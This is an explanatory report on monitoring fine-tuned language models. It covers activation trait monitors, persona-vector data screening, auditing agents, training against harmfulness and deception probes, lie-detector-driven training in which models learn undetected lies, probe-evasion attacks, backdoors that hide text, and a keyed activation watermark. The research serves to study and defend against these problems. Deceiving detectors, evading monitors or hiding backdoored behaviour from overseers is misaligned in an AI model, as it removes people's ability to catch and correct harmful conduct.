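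A checkpoint is labelled dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the rate it predicts is above 6%. If all 72 answers count, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so one answer can decide the label.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on three datasets not used for calibration, with three random seeds, and saved 13 checkpoints per run. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The best regressor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It missed 4 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

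| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, boosted trees | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits, linear regressor | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One direction for an "evil" character | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change, found without naming traits | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Distance the average activation had moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
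| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the adapter's weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The random forest's low false-alarm rate of 2.0% may be partly luck. Boosted trees, which also combine many decision trees, had a rate of 11.6%. The three regressors were almost equally accurate in cross-validation on the calibration data, so there was little reason to expect such a large gap.

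The safe runs were also a fairly easy test. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed safe had none, but they all used one dataset of number sequences, which barely moved the models' activations. Even for runs like these, zero false alarms in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22% per run.

The choice of directions mattered much more than the number of traits. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. A forest that used only honesty missed 2.8%. The seven traits mostly change together during fine-tuning, so they don't provide seven independent checks.

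The monitor gives almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart.

A timely alarm can still be useful because the provider can go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, on average, 93% of learning on the intended task happened before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where misalignment developed, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the task performance. An honest customer would therefore lose little task performance by accepting the earlier checkpoint.

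Calibration takes the most work. It required 12 training runs per model, with a behavioural test at each of 156 checkpoints. A provider that would otherwise test every checkpoint therefore saves tests only after monitoring more than 12 similar runs on the same model.

### Same prompts, different answers

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor that appears to detect misalignment could just be measuring how much the model has been trained. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took prompts from a dataset about extreme sports. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 answers that endorsed recklessness, and separately on 1,000 safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. They used three seeds, for 24 runs in total, and the reckless and safety-conscious runs for each model and seed differed only in the answers.

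By the end of training, the models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for the others. The monitor, which had not been refitted on this dataset, missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the 216 safe ones. The six missed checkpoints had measured misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close to the threshold.

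In Llama, the safe answers changed the seven traits 72% as much as the reckless ones did, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to what the model is learning as well as to how much its traits change. Writing style may also explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o wrote the safe answers while the reckless ones came from an existing dataset.

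### Where the monitor fails

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did worse on models whose weights were all trained than in the main tests, which used adapters. It missed 21.7% of these models' dangerous checkpoints with the random forest and 21.5% with boosted trees. In the runs on harmful advice, the traits changed in nearly the same direction as with adapters (cosine similarities of at least 0.91), but the change was complete within 10 steps instead of about 60, and the monitor's predictions were too low.

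The forest was still good at ranking dangerous checkpoints above safe ones (AUC 0.93), so the alarm threshold was less reliable than the directions. A lower threshold would have reduced the share of dangerous checkpoints missed to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms, but finding it required behavioural tests of the fully fine-tuned models. Similarly, rewording the instructions that define the traits hardly changed the ranking but raised the share missed from 1.8% to 8.8%.

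Missing calibration data weakened the monitor more. Nghiem and colleagues refitted the monitor without any of their three datasets of harmful advice, then tested it on those datasets. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included the reckless sports answers and 68.0% when it did not.

The 68% mostly reflects a shortage of dangerous examples in the calibration set, and doesn't show that the trait directions fail on unfamiliar topics. Without the sports data, the set contained no dangerous checkpoints for Qwen or Gemma and only three for Llama, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. A random forest averages the rates it was fitted on, so it can't predict a rate above 6% if none of those rates is above 6%. Mistral still had 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints, from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, and the monitor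 missed only 1.9% of Mistral's dangerous checkpoints on the unfamiliar advice.

The monitor's results also varied on larger models. When calibrated only on the four smaller models, the forest missed no dangerous checkpoints on Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) but missed all of them on a Qwen model of the same size. Calibrating it on that Qwen model's own runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%.

Nghiem and colleagues found that the monitor never raised an alarm, at any threshold they used, on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. This is probably because it measures change since the start of the run, so it does not register misalignment that was already there. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at low thresholds. At a threshold of 22%, which also redefined "dangerous" as a rate above 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and had a 10% false-alarm rate.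 A provider can avoid the problem by always starting from its own clean model, but not if it lets customers continue from an unchecked earlier fine-tune.

### Ordinary changes are not attacks

None of these figures measures how well an adversary would do, because nobody designed the training data to fool the monitor or used the monitor's scores to choose between datasets. An attacker on a fine-tuning service can't cause most of these failures, because the provider chooses the starting model and whether to train an adapter or all the weights. A customer who only supplies data also can't train the model directly against the monitor's score, as someone who holds the weights could.

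The gap in calibration data is the failure most relevant to an attack, because the customer chooses the fine-tuning data and the provider can calibrate only on dangers it has thought of. The 68% figure is not an estimate of an attacker's success rate, which would probably be lower against a provider with varied calibration data and could be higher if the attacker knows what the provider left out.

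Nghiem and colleagues say their evaluation gives no guarantees about deliberately hidden backdoors or evaluation-aware behaviour, in which a model acts differently when it recognises a test. The monitor reads activations on neutral prompts and learns to predict answers to a standard set of questions, so a model that misbehaves only in a particular context may appear normal on both the prompts and the questions.

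Such models can arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common treatments for emergent misalignment can appear to work while leaving the model just as misaligned whenever a certain trigger is present. The triggers can be hard to predict, so adding more neutral prompts may not reveal them.

### Scoring the data before training

A provider can also screen a dataset before training on it. The simplest screen is a content filter, which checks the text of each example. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), let the provider screen the data using the model's activations.

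A persona vector is a direction associated with a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated method can extract one from only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between average activations with and without the trait, much like the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example. The original model first writes its own answer, y′, to the example's prompt, x. The screen then compares that answer with the one in the dataset, y:

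score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector and a is the activation for a prompt and answer. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the dataset's answer produces the activation (5, 5), and the model's own answer produces (5, 0). The projections onto v are 7 and 3, so the score is 7 − 3 = 4. If the model's own answer also had a projection of 7, the score would be 0, meaning the example would not push the model further towards the trait.

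According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the corresponding trait afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

To test the idea, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets in which half the examples were bad. They scored every example by several methods, removed those with the highest scores and retrained, which substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset, so the highest-scoring examples were particularly influential.

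Persona scores worked well when the training data was close in subject to the trait, as bad medical advice is to "evil". They were less reliable on maths problems with mistakes. Methods that estimate each example's effect on the weights did better there, but took about eight times as long to score 1,000 examples.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real collection of conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% with the safest ratings on a simplified persona score gave an "evil" score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The filter prevented most of the increase, though the increase was small to begin with.

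Other internal signals also respond to bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature whose activation rises when as little as 5% of the training data is incorrect. A provider can compute such signals on the exact model it is about to train, which gives it an advantage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that scores estimating each example's influence worked best on the model that produced them and only partly carried over to other models.

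Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested persona vectors in a harder setting by training a Qwen model on false versions of 12 facts, with two datasets per fact that made the same false claim in different ways. For 11 of the 12 facts, the same kind of dataset made the model more misaligned than the other did. Content filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, although they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

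On persona vectors, both kinds of false dataset scored higher than true versions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two kinds scored about the same, so the vectors could not show which would do more harm. Persona vectors also measure only the traits that someone has thought to include. A truthfulness probe was a better guide, but only after training. Misalignment was worse when the probe showed that the model still represented the true fact while stating the false one. For the more harmful kind of dataset, the correlation across facts was 0.96.

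In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude that current defences for fine-tuning services are ineffective because data that looks harmless can still introduce harmful behaviour.

### Auditing the whole job

A provider can look for patterns across the whole dataset, rather than judging each example separately, and then check what the model learned from them. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent does this. It is a language model that chooses its own tests and then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

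Egler and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes. Every harmful dataset had passed the fine-tuning service's existing checks. They then compared agents that had different tools:

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
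| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions, and a benchmark adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At strict false-positive rates, an agent that could inspect both the data and the model had more than twice the detection rate of one that could only read the data, which supports inspecting both. The agent with access to both could form a theory about what the customer was teaching the model, then question the model to test it. In one case, it worked out an encoding from the training examples and used it to get harmful answers that ordinary questions had not revealed.

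The advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Each set of tools was tested on only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm. A few audits can therefore change the results a lot. An agent with every tool except code execution had a detection rate of 4.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, but 59.5% at a 5% rate. On AUC, which covers all thresholds, the agent that only read the data scored higher (0.849) than the agent with every tool (0.811).

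Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the conclusions of ten separate audits of the same fine-tune and let it investigate further. By reading only the training data and questioning both models, the second agent detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

Some of the high scores for harmless fine-tunes were arguably correct. For example, a model fine-tuned on a language with little training data sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Reviewing false alarms is more practical for fine-tuning jobs than for a chat service. At a 1% false alarm rate, 10,000 harmless jobs would produce about 100 alarms, few enough for people to examine.

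The 56.2% result still comes from attackers who had not adapted to the agent. The harmful datasets came from earlier research, and their designers could not have known about the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Egler and colleagues suggest giving the agent access to activations through probes or comparisons between the two models. That could also address a weakness of the trait monitor, which uses the same 115 prompts for every customer. An agent that had read the training data could choose prompts more likely to reveal what the model had learned, and the monitor could measure the seven traits on those prompts. Neither team tested this combination.

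## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

A developer can use a probe's score to train a model as well as to monitor it, with each training step favouring activations the probe rates as harmless. The model may then stop the harmful behaviour, or it may keep the behaviour and change only its activations, so that the probe no longer detects it.

Because of that second possibility, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, calls this a normal area of interpretability research. Nanda doesn't know whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

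The answer also matters for attackers, because someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and has a copy of the probe can use the same training for the opposite purpose, to hide harmful behavior from the probe.

### Three ways to treat the probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at ICML in 2026, started with models that comply with harmful requests and used probes to make them safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which appears to be a fuller account of the same project, reports the numerical results. The models were a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction the researchers had removed and an early Mistral model that was never trained to refuse.

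The researchers fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. They then trained an adapter on the model to lower the probe's scores, without giving the model any examples of refusals. At each training step, the model wrote answers to a mixture of prompts and the probe scored every token. A second part of the training signal kept the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

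They treated the probe in three ways:

- **Frozen.** The probe stayed as it was at the start.
- **Continuously updated.** After each training step, they ran the 1,500 labelled answers through the current model and trained the probe further on the new activations.
- **Retrained.** After each step, they discarded the probe and fitted a new one from scratch.

They also compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 does. They kept each run's safest checkpoint among those that retained at least 95% of the model's general ability, and tested it on 40 new harmful requests. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (fully useful to someone who wants to do harm). The table gives the average scores.

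| Treatment of the probe | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Models trained against a frozen probe soon passed it completely but still gave harmful answers. Refitting the probe during training made the models much safer. The Llama model with its original safety training scored 0.09 on the same requests, so the best results match or beat conventional safety training on this measure. Neither of the two refitting methods was consistently better, and with only 40 requests, the smaller differences may be noise.

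### Why the frozen probe stopped working

Suppose three harmful texts score 3, 4 and 5 on a probe, three harmless ones score −1, 0 and 1, and the threshold is 2. The probe flags all the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones. Training then lowers every score by 3. The harmful texts now score 0, 1 and 2, and the harmless ones −4, −3 and −2. No score exceeds 2, so the probe flags nothing and the evasion rate is 100%.

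But the two groups' scores are as far apart as before. Every harmful text still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1.00. A developer who refits the probe on the current model can move the threshold to −1, and the probe will again flag exactly the three harmful texts.

The real models behaved similarly. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the fixed threshold. After the models were trained against a frozen probe, newly fitted linear probes had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

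The example also suggests why refitting the probe during training changes what the model learns. If the threshold falls with the scores, lowering all the scores doesn't reduce the penalty. The penalty falls only if the model's answers become more like those labelled harmless, and the most direct way to achieve that is to write something harmless.

In these runs, the updated probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Messenger's second check requires a model's harmfulness direction to stay close to the original model's, so it might reject a model that this training had made safer. However, Messenger fits directions by a different method.

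Scores can also drift when nobody trains against the probe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) took a probe fitted to an intact model and applied it to copies compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts partly restored the probe's decisions, with an average gain of 9 to 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But a new threshold can't improve how the probe ranks prompts, and its AUC on that ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. A classifier that read only the words of the prompts scored 0.81, so in the worst case reading activations added almost nothing.

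Resetting a threshold takes little work because harmless texts are easy to find. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that refitting the whole probe means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and fitting again. The paper tested whether developers could skip this work by applying probes from four base models, unchanged, to later models trained from them. The probes transferred to the distilled models, which had learned from another model's output, even though the activations had rotated. So further training doesn't necessarily break an old probe, at least when nobody is training against it.

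### Safer answers, few refusals

The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model produced a recipe for chicken fajitas, which defined a "bomb" as an exceptionally flavourful dish. Other answers looked compliant but were unusable, such as a program made up of placeholders.

A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. This makes the lowest scores in the table less impressive, because a model that produces nonsense when asked about weapons scores near 0. The probe penalises harmful answers but doesn't indicate what a good answer would be. The damage was mostly confined to harmful requests. General ability stayed within the 5% allowance, and the models refused no more than 6% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

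Training the reasoning model Qwen3-14B for honesty against updated deception probes made its answers more consistent with its beliefs. On 100 prompts that pressed it to contradict those beliefs, the share of consistent answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of linear probes. The answers remained coherent, and the model lost no general ability. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a probe-trained one pointed out that the claim was false.

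The new safeguards resisted some attacks better than ordinary safety training did. One attack writes the first words of the model's reply so that it begins by agreeing. Under this attack, the ordinary Llama model scored 0.59 for harmfulness, while the Llama models trained with updated probes scored 0.14 and 0.07. Removing refusal directions raised the ordinary model's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07, perhaps because these models rarely refuse anyway.

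After fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone, the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama model stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning overrides the small change stored in the adapter, but they haven't tested this. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model could therefore remove its safeguards by accident. The researchers also caution that none of their attacks was adapted to the probes.

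### How much of the signal survives

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* claims that the training leaves the model as easy to monitor as before. New linear probes fitted to the models trained with updated probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty.

This is good evidence that the training did not erase the distinction between harmful and harmless text, but weaker evidence that a monitor would still work in practice. A probe with an AUC of 0.88 misranks 12 in every 100 pairs of harmful and harmless answers, and the researchers don't report how many harmful answers it would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. In the main test, the probe also read labelled answers from an existing dataset rather than answers written by the trained model. A model could represent harm less clearly in its own text than in text from other sources.

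The signal may also reflect the subject more than the behaviour. When the researchers ran a new probe over another of the "bomb" recipes, the word "bomb" scored highest, although the answer was harmless. On the questions used to measure honesty, the dishonesty probes were poor monitors even before training, with an AUC of 0.73, which fell to between 0.69 and 0.72 afterwards.

An earlier experiment, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), suggests that how the probe's score reaches the model matters. In the main case, the training program calculated how each adapter weight affected the score and used this to adjust the weights, which gives training a direct way to change activations so that they evade the probe. Wehner and Fritz also tried a less direct method. A small Gemma model wrote five answers to each toxic comment, a probe picked the least and most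 toxic answers, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one.

When probe scores determined which answers the model was trained to prefer, the share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes fitted afterwards had an AUC of 0.93. When a classifier that read only text picked the answers instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but new probes performed worse, with an AUC of 0.77. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer answers by probe score favors preserving whatever the probe detects.

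Putting the probe's score directly into the training signal did little to limit toxicity when the model was trained on toxic comments: it reached 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, and new probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Each condition had one training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference in toxicity amounts to three answers.

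### When training produces honesty and when it produces better lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a setting that rewards lying. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app, and the background includes a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to children.

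One study trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies, then simulated people using it to label the rest. These labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2, and a detected lie at −1. Valuing an undetected lie above the truth is somewhat reasonable, since someone who can't spot a lie unaided may well prefer the more pleasing answer.

Cundy and Gleave trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting preferences, using either DPO or GRPO. DPO used only the answers already in the dataset. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score best on a model of the labellers' preferences.

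Models trained with GRPO lied far more often when the detector was weaker. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies during labelling, and in 93% when it caught 57%. In the second case, nearly all of the lies got past the detector. The lying rate jumped above 85% once the detection rate dropped below roughly 70% to 75%. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. For example, one trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers.

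A short calculation shows that the GRPO models had found the detector's blind spots. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying earns more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if p, the detection rate, is below one third. At a detection rate of 57%, indiscriminate lying earns about 0.3, so honesty should have earned more. Lying earned more only because the model had learned lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss. It can learn such lies under GRPO because it tries many answers and learns which ones score well, whereas DPO gives it only two fixed answers per question to learn from.

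Penalizing the model for moving away from an honest reference model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought lying down towards zero. With very weak penalties, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. In this dataset, raising the detection rate from about 68% to about 91% increased the false positive rate on truthful answers from 0.1% to 1%. A developer who sets a strict threshold to avoid false alarms may therefore be training the model to lie.

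The detector in this experiment read the activations of the original model, which training did not change, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own activations. All the evasion was in the wording of the answers. Cundy and Gleave note that the detector relied partly on how a sentence was phrased. Many of the successful lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false positives.

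These detection-rate thresholds come from one dataset and simulated labellers, and their exact values would probably differ elsewhere. They may also rise with better training methods, since GRPO generally produced more lying at the same detection rate when Cundy and Gleave gave it a more accurate model of the labellers' preferences. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, used deception probes in reinforcement learning. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the outcomes in both studies depended on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and how strongly training kept the model near its starting point.

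Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

### The limits of refitting

Unlike the developers in these experiments, attackers want to defeat later monitors, and they have had some success. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attacks defeated several kinds of activation monitor, but that evading the monitors made the model worse at a complex task, writing database code. *Neural Chameleons* reports that models fine-tuned to evade monitors could evade ones that researchers fitted only after the fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

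The second finding makes refitting much less reassuring than it seemed. Refitting helps when the only problem is that the old probe no longer matches where the model represents the behaviour, as with ordinary drift and the frozen probes in the main case. It may not help when someone has prepared the model in advance to evade future probes. A probe refitted on such a model may get a high AUC on the test examples and still miss the behaviour when the model is in use.

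How much a defender can rely on refitting the probe therefore depends on who trained the model. A developer who controls every training step can refit the probe throughout, and there is fairly good evidence that this works. But a defender who receives a finished model from a stranger can refit the probe only after training is over, and a good result then provides little evidence that the probe would work on a carefully prepared model.

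The two findings also differ on whether the need to stay useful protects a monitor. Evasion reduced the model's ability when it had to do something complicated, which supports the idea that a model can't easily hide information it is working with. But the fine-tuned models lost little ability, which suggests that an attacker who controls the weights can sometimes avoid most of that loss.

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) reports a case in which hiding was much harder. The models had a backdoor that made them ignore any text between certain markers, so a summary, for example, would leave it out. The test measured whether probes could use the model's activations to pick out the ignored text from a set of possibilities, where random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

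When Russinovich trained a Gemma model against such a probe, new probes still identified the text 30% of the time. The training also damaged the model's general ability and destroyed the backdoor, so the model went back to revealing the text in more than 90% of cases. A different version of the backdoor reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, 2.7%, but left another trace in the model's attention. Later tokens attended to the marked text only 0.42 times as much as to the neighbouring text, compared with 1.97 times in the original model. When Russinovich trained a model to keep this ratio normal, it mostly stopped ignoring the text, and probes could identify the text perfectly.

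No attack in this test kept the backdoor working while evading both the probe and the attention check, which supports using monitors that measure different things. Russinovich doesn't claim that such an attack is impossible, and the test assumes that the defender knows or suspects which markers trigger the backdoor. The attacks' failure is still somewhat encouraging for defenders, because ignored text should be easier to hide than a dangerous request, which the model has to process to answer.

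### Hardening the model

Defenders can also change the model to suit the probe. In adversarial hardening, the developer holds a probe fixed, searches for inputs whose harmful activations the probe classifies as harmless, and trains the model until it flags those inputs too. The developer then repeats the process with new attacks. The aim is to keep harmful activations where the probe detects them, which is the reverse of the frozen-probe failure.

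Hardening makes a probe take more effort to fool, but attackers can still fool it. In two small Llama models hardened this way, the probes caught every harmful answer from attacks not designed to evade them. Attacks aimed at the probes became harder to catch as the attacker used more computation, and the strongest escaped detection entirely while the answers remained almost as harmful. These attackers had the full parameters of both the model and the probes, and altered the vectors that represent the input text, which someone who only types prompts can't do. The experiments included no matching models without hardening, so the results don't measure how much protection it added.

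The hardened models had learned to produce a signal that the probes could easily read, and removing it made attacks harder to detect. Stronger attacks suppressed the signal or outweighed it with larger changes elsewhere in the activations. Hardening had therefore trained the models to produce the signal under the attacks used in training, but they could still produce a harmful answer without it.

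## A monitor that depends on a secret key

The attackers who defeated hardened probes had the full parameters of both the model and the probes. A provider can keep these parameters private, but an attacker may not need them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, an attacker who practised on a substitute detector usually beat the hidden one, presumably because the two detectors had learned similar things. Aremu and colleagues designed activation watermarking to make substitutes less useful. The provider picks a secret random direction in the model's activation space and trains the model to shift its activations along that direction when it gives a harmful answer.

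### Rehearsing against a public monitor

Kerckhoffs' principle, which the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs put forward in 1883, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak because many people have to know them, and some of those people publish, change jobs or make mistakes. Few people need the key, and its owner can replace it after a leak.

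*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) applies the principle to a text watermark, a hidden statistical signal in what a language model writes. Everything about the watermark is public except its seed, a number that determines which words the model favours in each sentence. Someone who wants to forge the watermark has to work out those words from watermarked text.

Most monitors of language models have no key. Anyone can download the most widely used guard models, which read text and label it safe or unsafe, and the same text always gets the same result. Suppose a guard model catches 95% of harmful answers. An attacker without a copy has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer past it. An attacker with a copy can test answers without the provider seeing, and needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that passes. If the provider uses the same guard model and threshold, that answer will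 pass there too. The 95% detection rate then measures how much private testing the attacker needs, and is a poor measure of the risk of being caught.

An attacker can still build a copy of a keyed monitor and test answers against it, but the copy has a different key, so an answer that passes the copy may not pass the real monitor.

### How the watermark works

The provider sets up the monitor as follows:

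1. **Draw the key.** Use a secret number to generate a random vector, w, with as many entries as the activations in a chosen layer.
2. **Fine-tune the model.** On examples of harmful answers, train the activations to point towards w. On harmless answers, train them to point the opposite way. A second part of the training signal keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.
3. **Set the threshold.** Score a separate set of harmless answers and choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed.
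4. **Monitor.** Score each answer the model gives to users, and raise an alert if the score is above the threshold.

On harmful examples, the training starts at the first token that a guard model judged unsafe and becomes stronger towards the end of the example, where harmful content is usually most explicit. The model therefore learns to signal what a text monitor would have recognised, and the watermark may repeat that monitor's mistakes.

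The score is a weighted average over the n tokens of the answer:

score = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here cₜ is the cosine similarity between w and the activation at token t, and the weight rₜ is t/n, so later tokens count for more. Suppose an answer has four tokens with cosine similarities of −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is 0.425/2.5, or 0.17. An unweighted average would be 0.10. Averaging stops one odd token from setting off an alert, but a small amount of harmful content in a long answer may not raise the score enough to set one off either. Aremu and colleagues report occasional misses of this kind.

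Like other activation monitors, the watermark takes almost no compute to run. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one GPU.

### Why a random direction is hard to guess

In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between any vector and the d axes add up to 1. A random vector favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is therefore

1/√d

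The typical size of one coordinate of a random unit vector is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred, and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096, a common size for activations. Any fixed direction can serve as one of the axes, so the same values apply to the cosine similarity between the provider's key and a key that an attacker draws at random. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that this similarity exceeds 0.08, five times the typical value, is less than one in a million.

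An ordinary probe lacks this protection, because its direction comes from the model and a second probe tends to find it again.

Because random directions barely overlap, a provider can use several at once. Aremu and colleagues taught a model secrets about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate direction. When the model revealed a secret, the strongest signal identified the right person 80% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. The monitors for individual people caught 80% of disclosures on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. That rate is a rough estimate, because it amounts to about one false alarm in the test's 11,900 negative examples. Recognising a memorised secret is also easier than recognising harm in general.

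Monitors with orthogonal keys are not necessarily independent. The key determines the signal's direction, but the training examples and how the model represents harmfulness determine when the signal appears. If the model doesn't represent an answer as harmful, the signal may be weak for every key.

### Evasion with and without knowledge of the monitor

Aremu and colleagues tested the watermark on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the watermark with two guard models, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, and with ActProbe, an ordinary activation probe trained on the same data. A GPT model judged which answers were harmful.

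The main attack was AutoDAN, an automated search for prompts that get harmful answers. The uninformed version ignored the monitor, while the informed version also searched for prompts that evaded a substitute monitor. For the watermark, the substitute had a different key from the real monitor. The table gives evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Uninformed attack | Informed attack | Better attack of the two |
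|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| ActProbe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

In the headline result, informed attackers evaded the watermark 37% of the time and the other three monitors 79% to 93% of the time. But the uninformed attack evaded the watermark 68% of the time, and an attacker who knows about the watermark can still use that attack. The fairer figure for the watermark is therefore 68%, compared with 88% to 93% for the other monitors by the same standard. The watermark is still the best of the four, but it reduces evasion by about a quarter rather than by more than half, as in the headline result.

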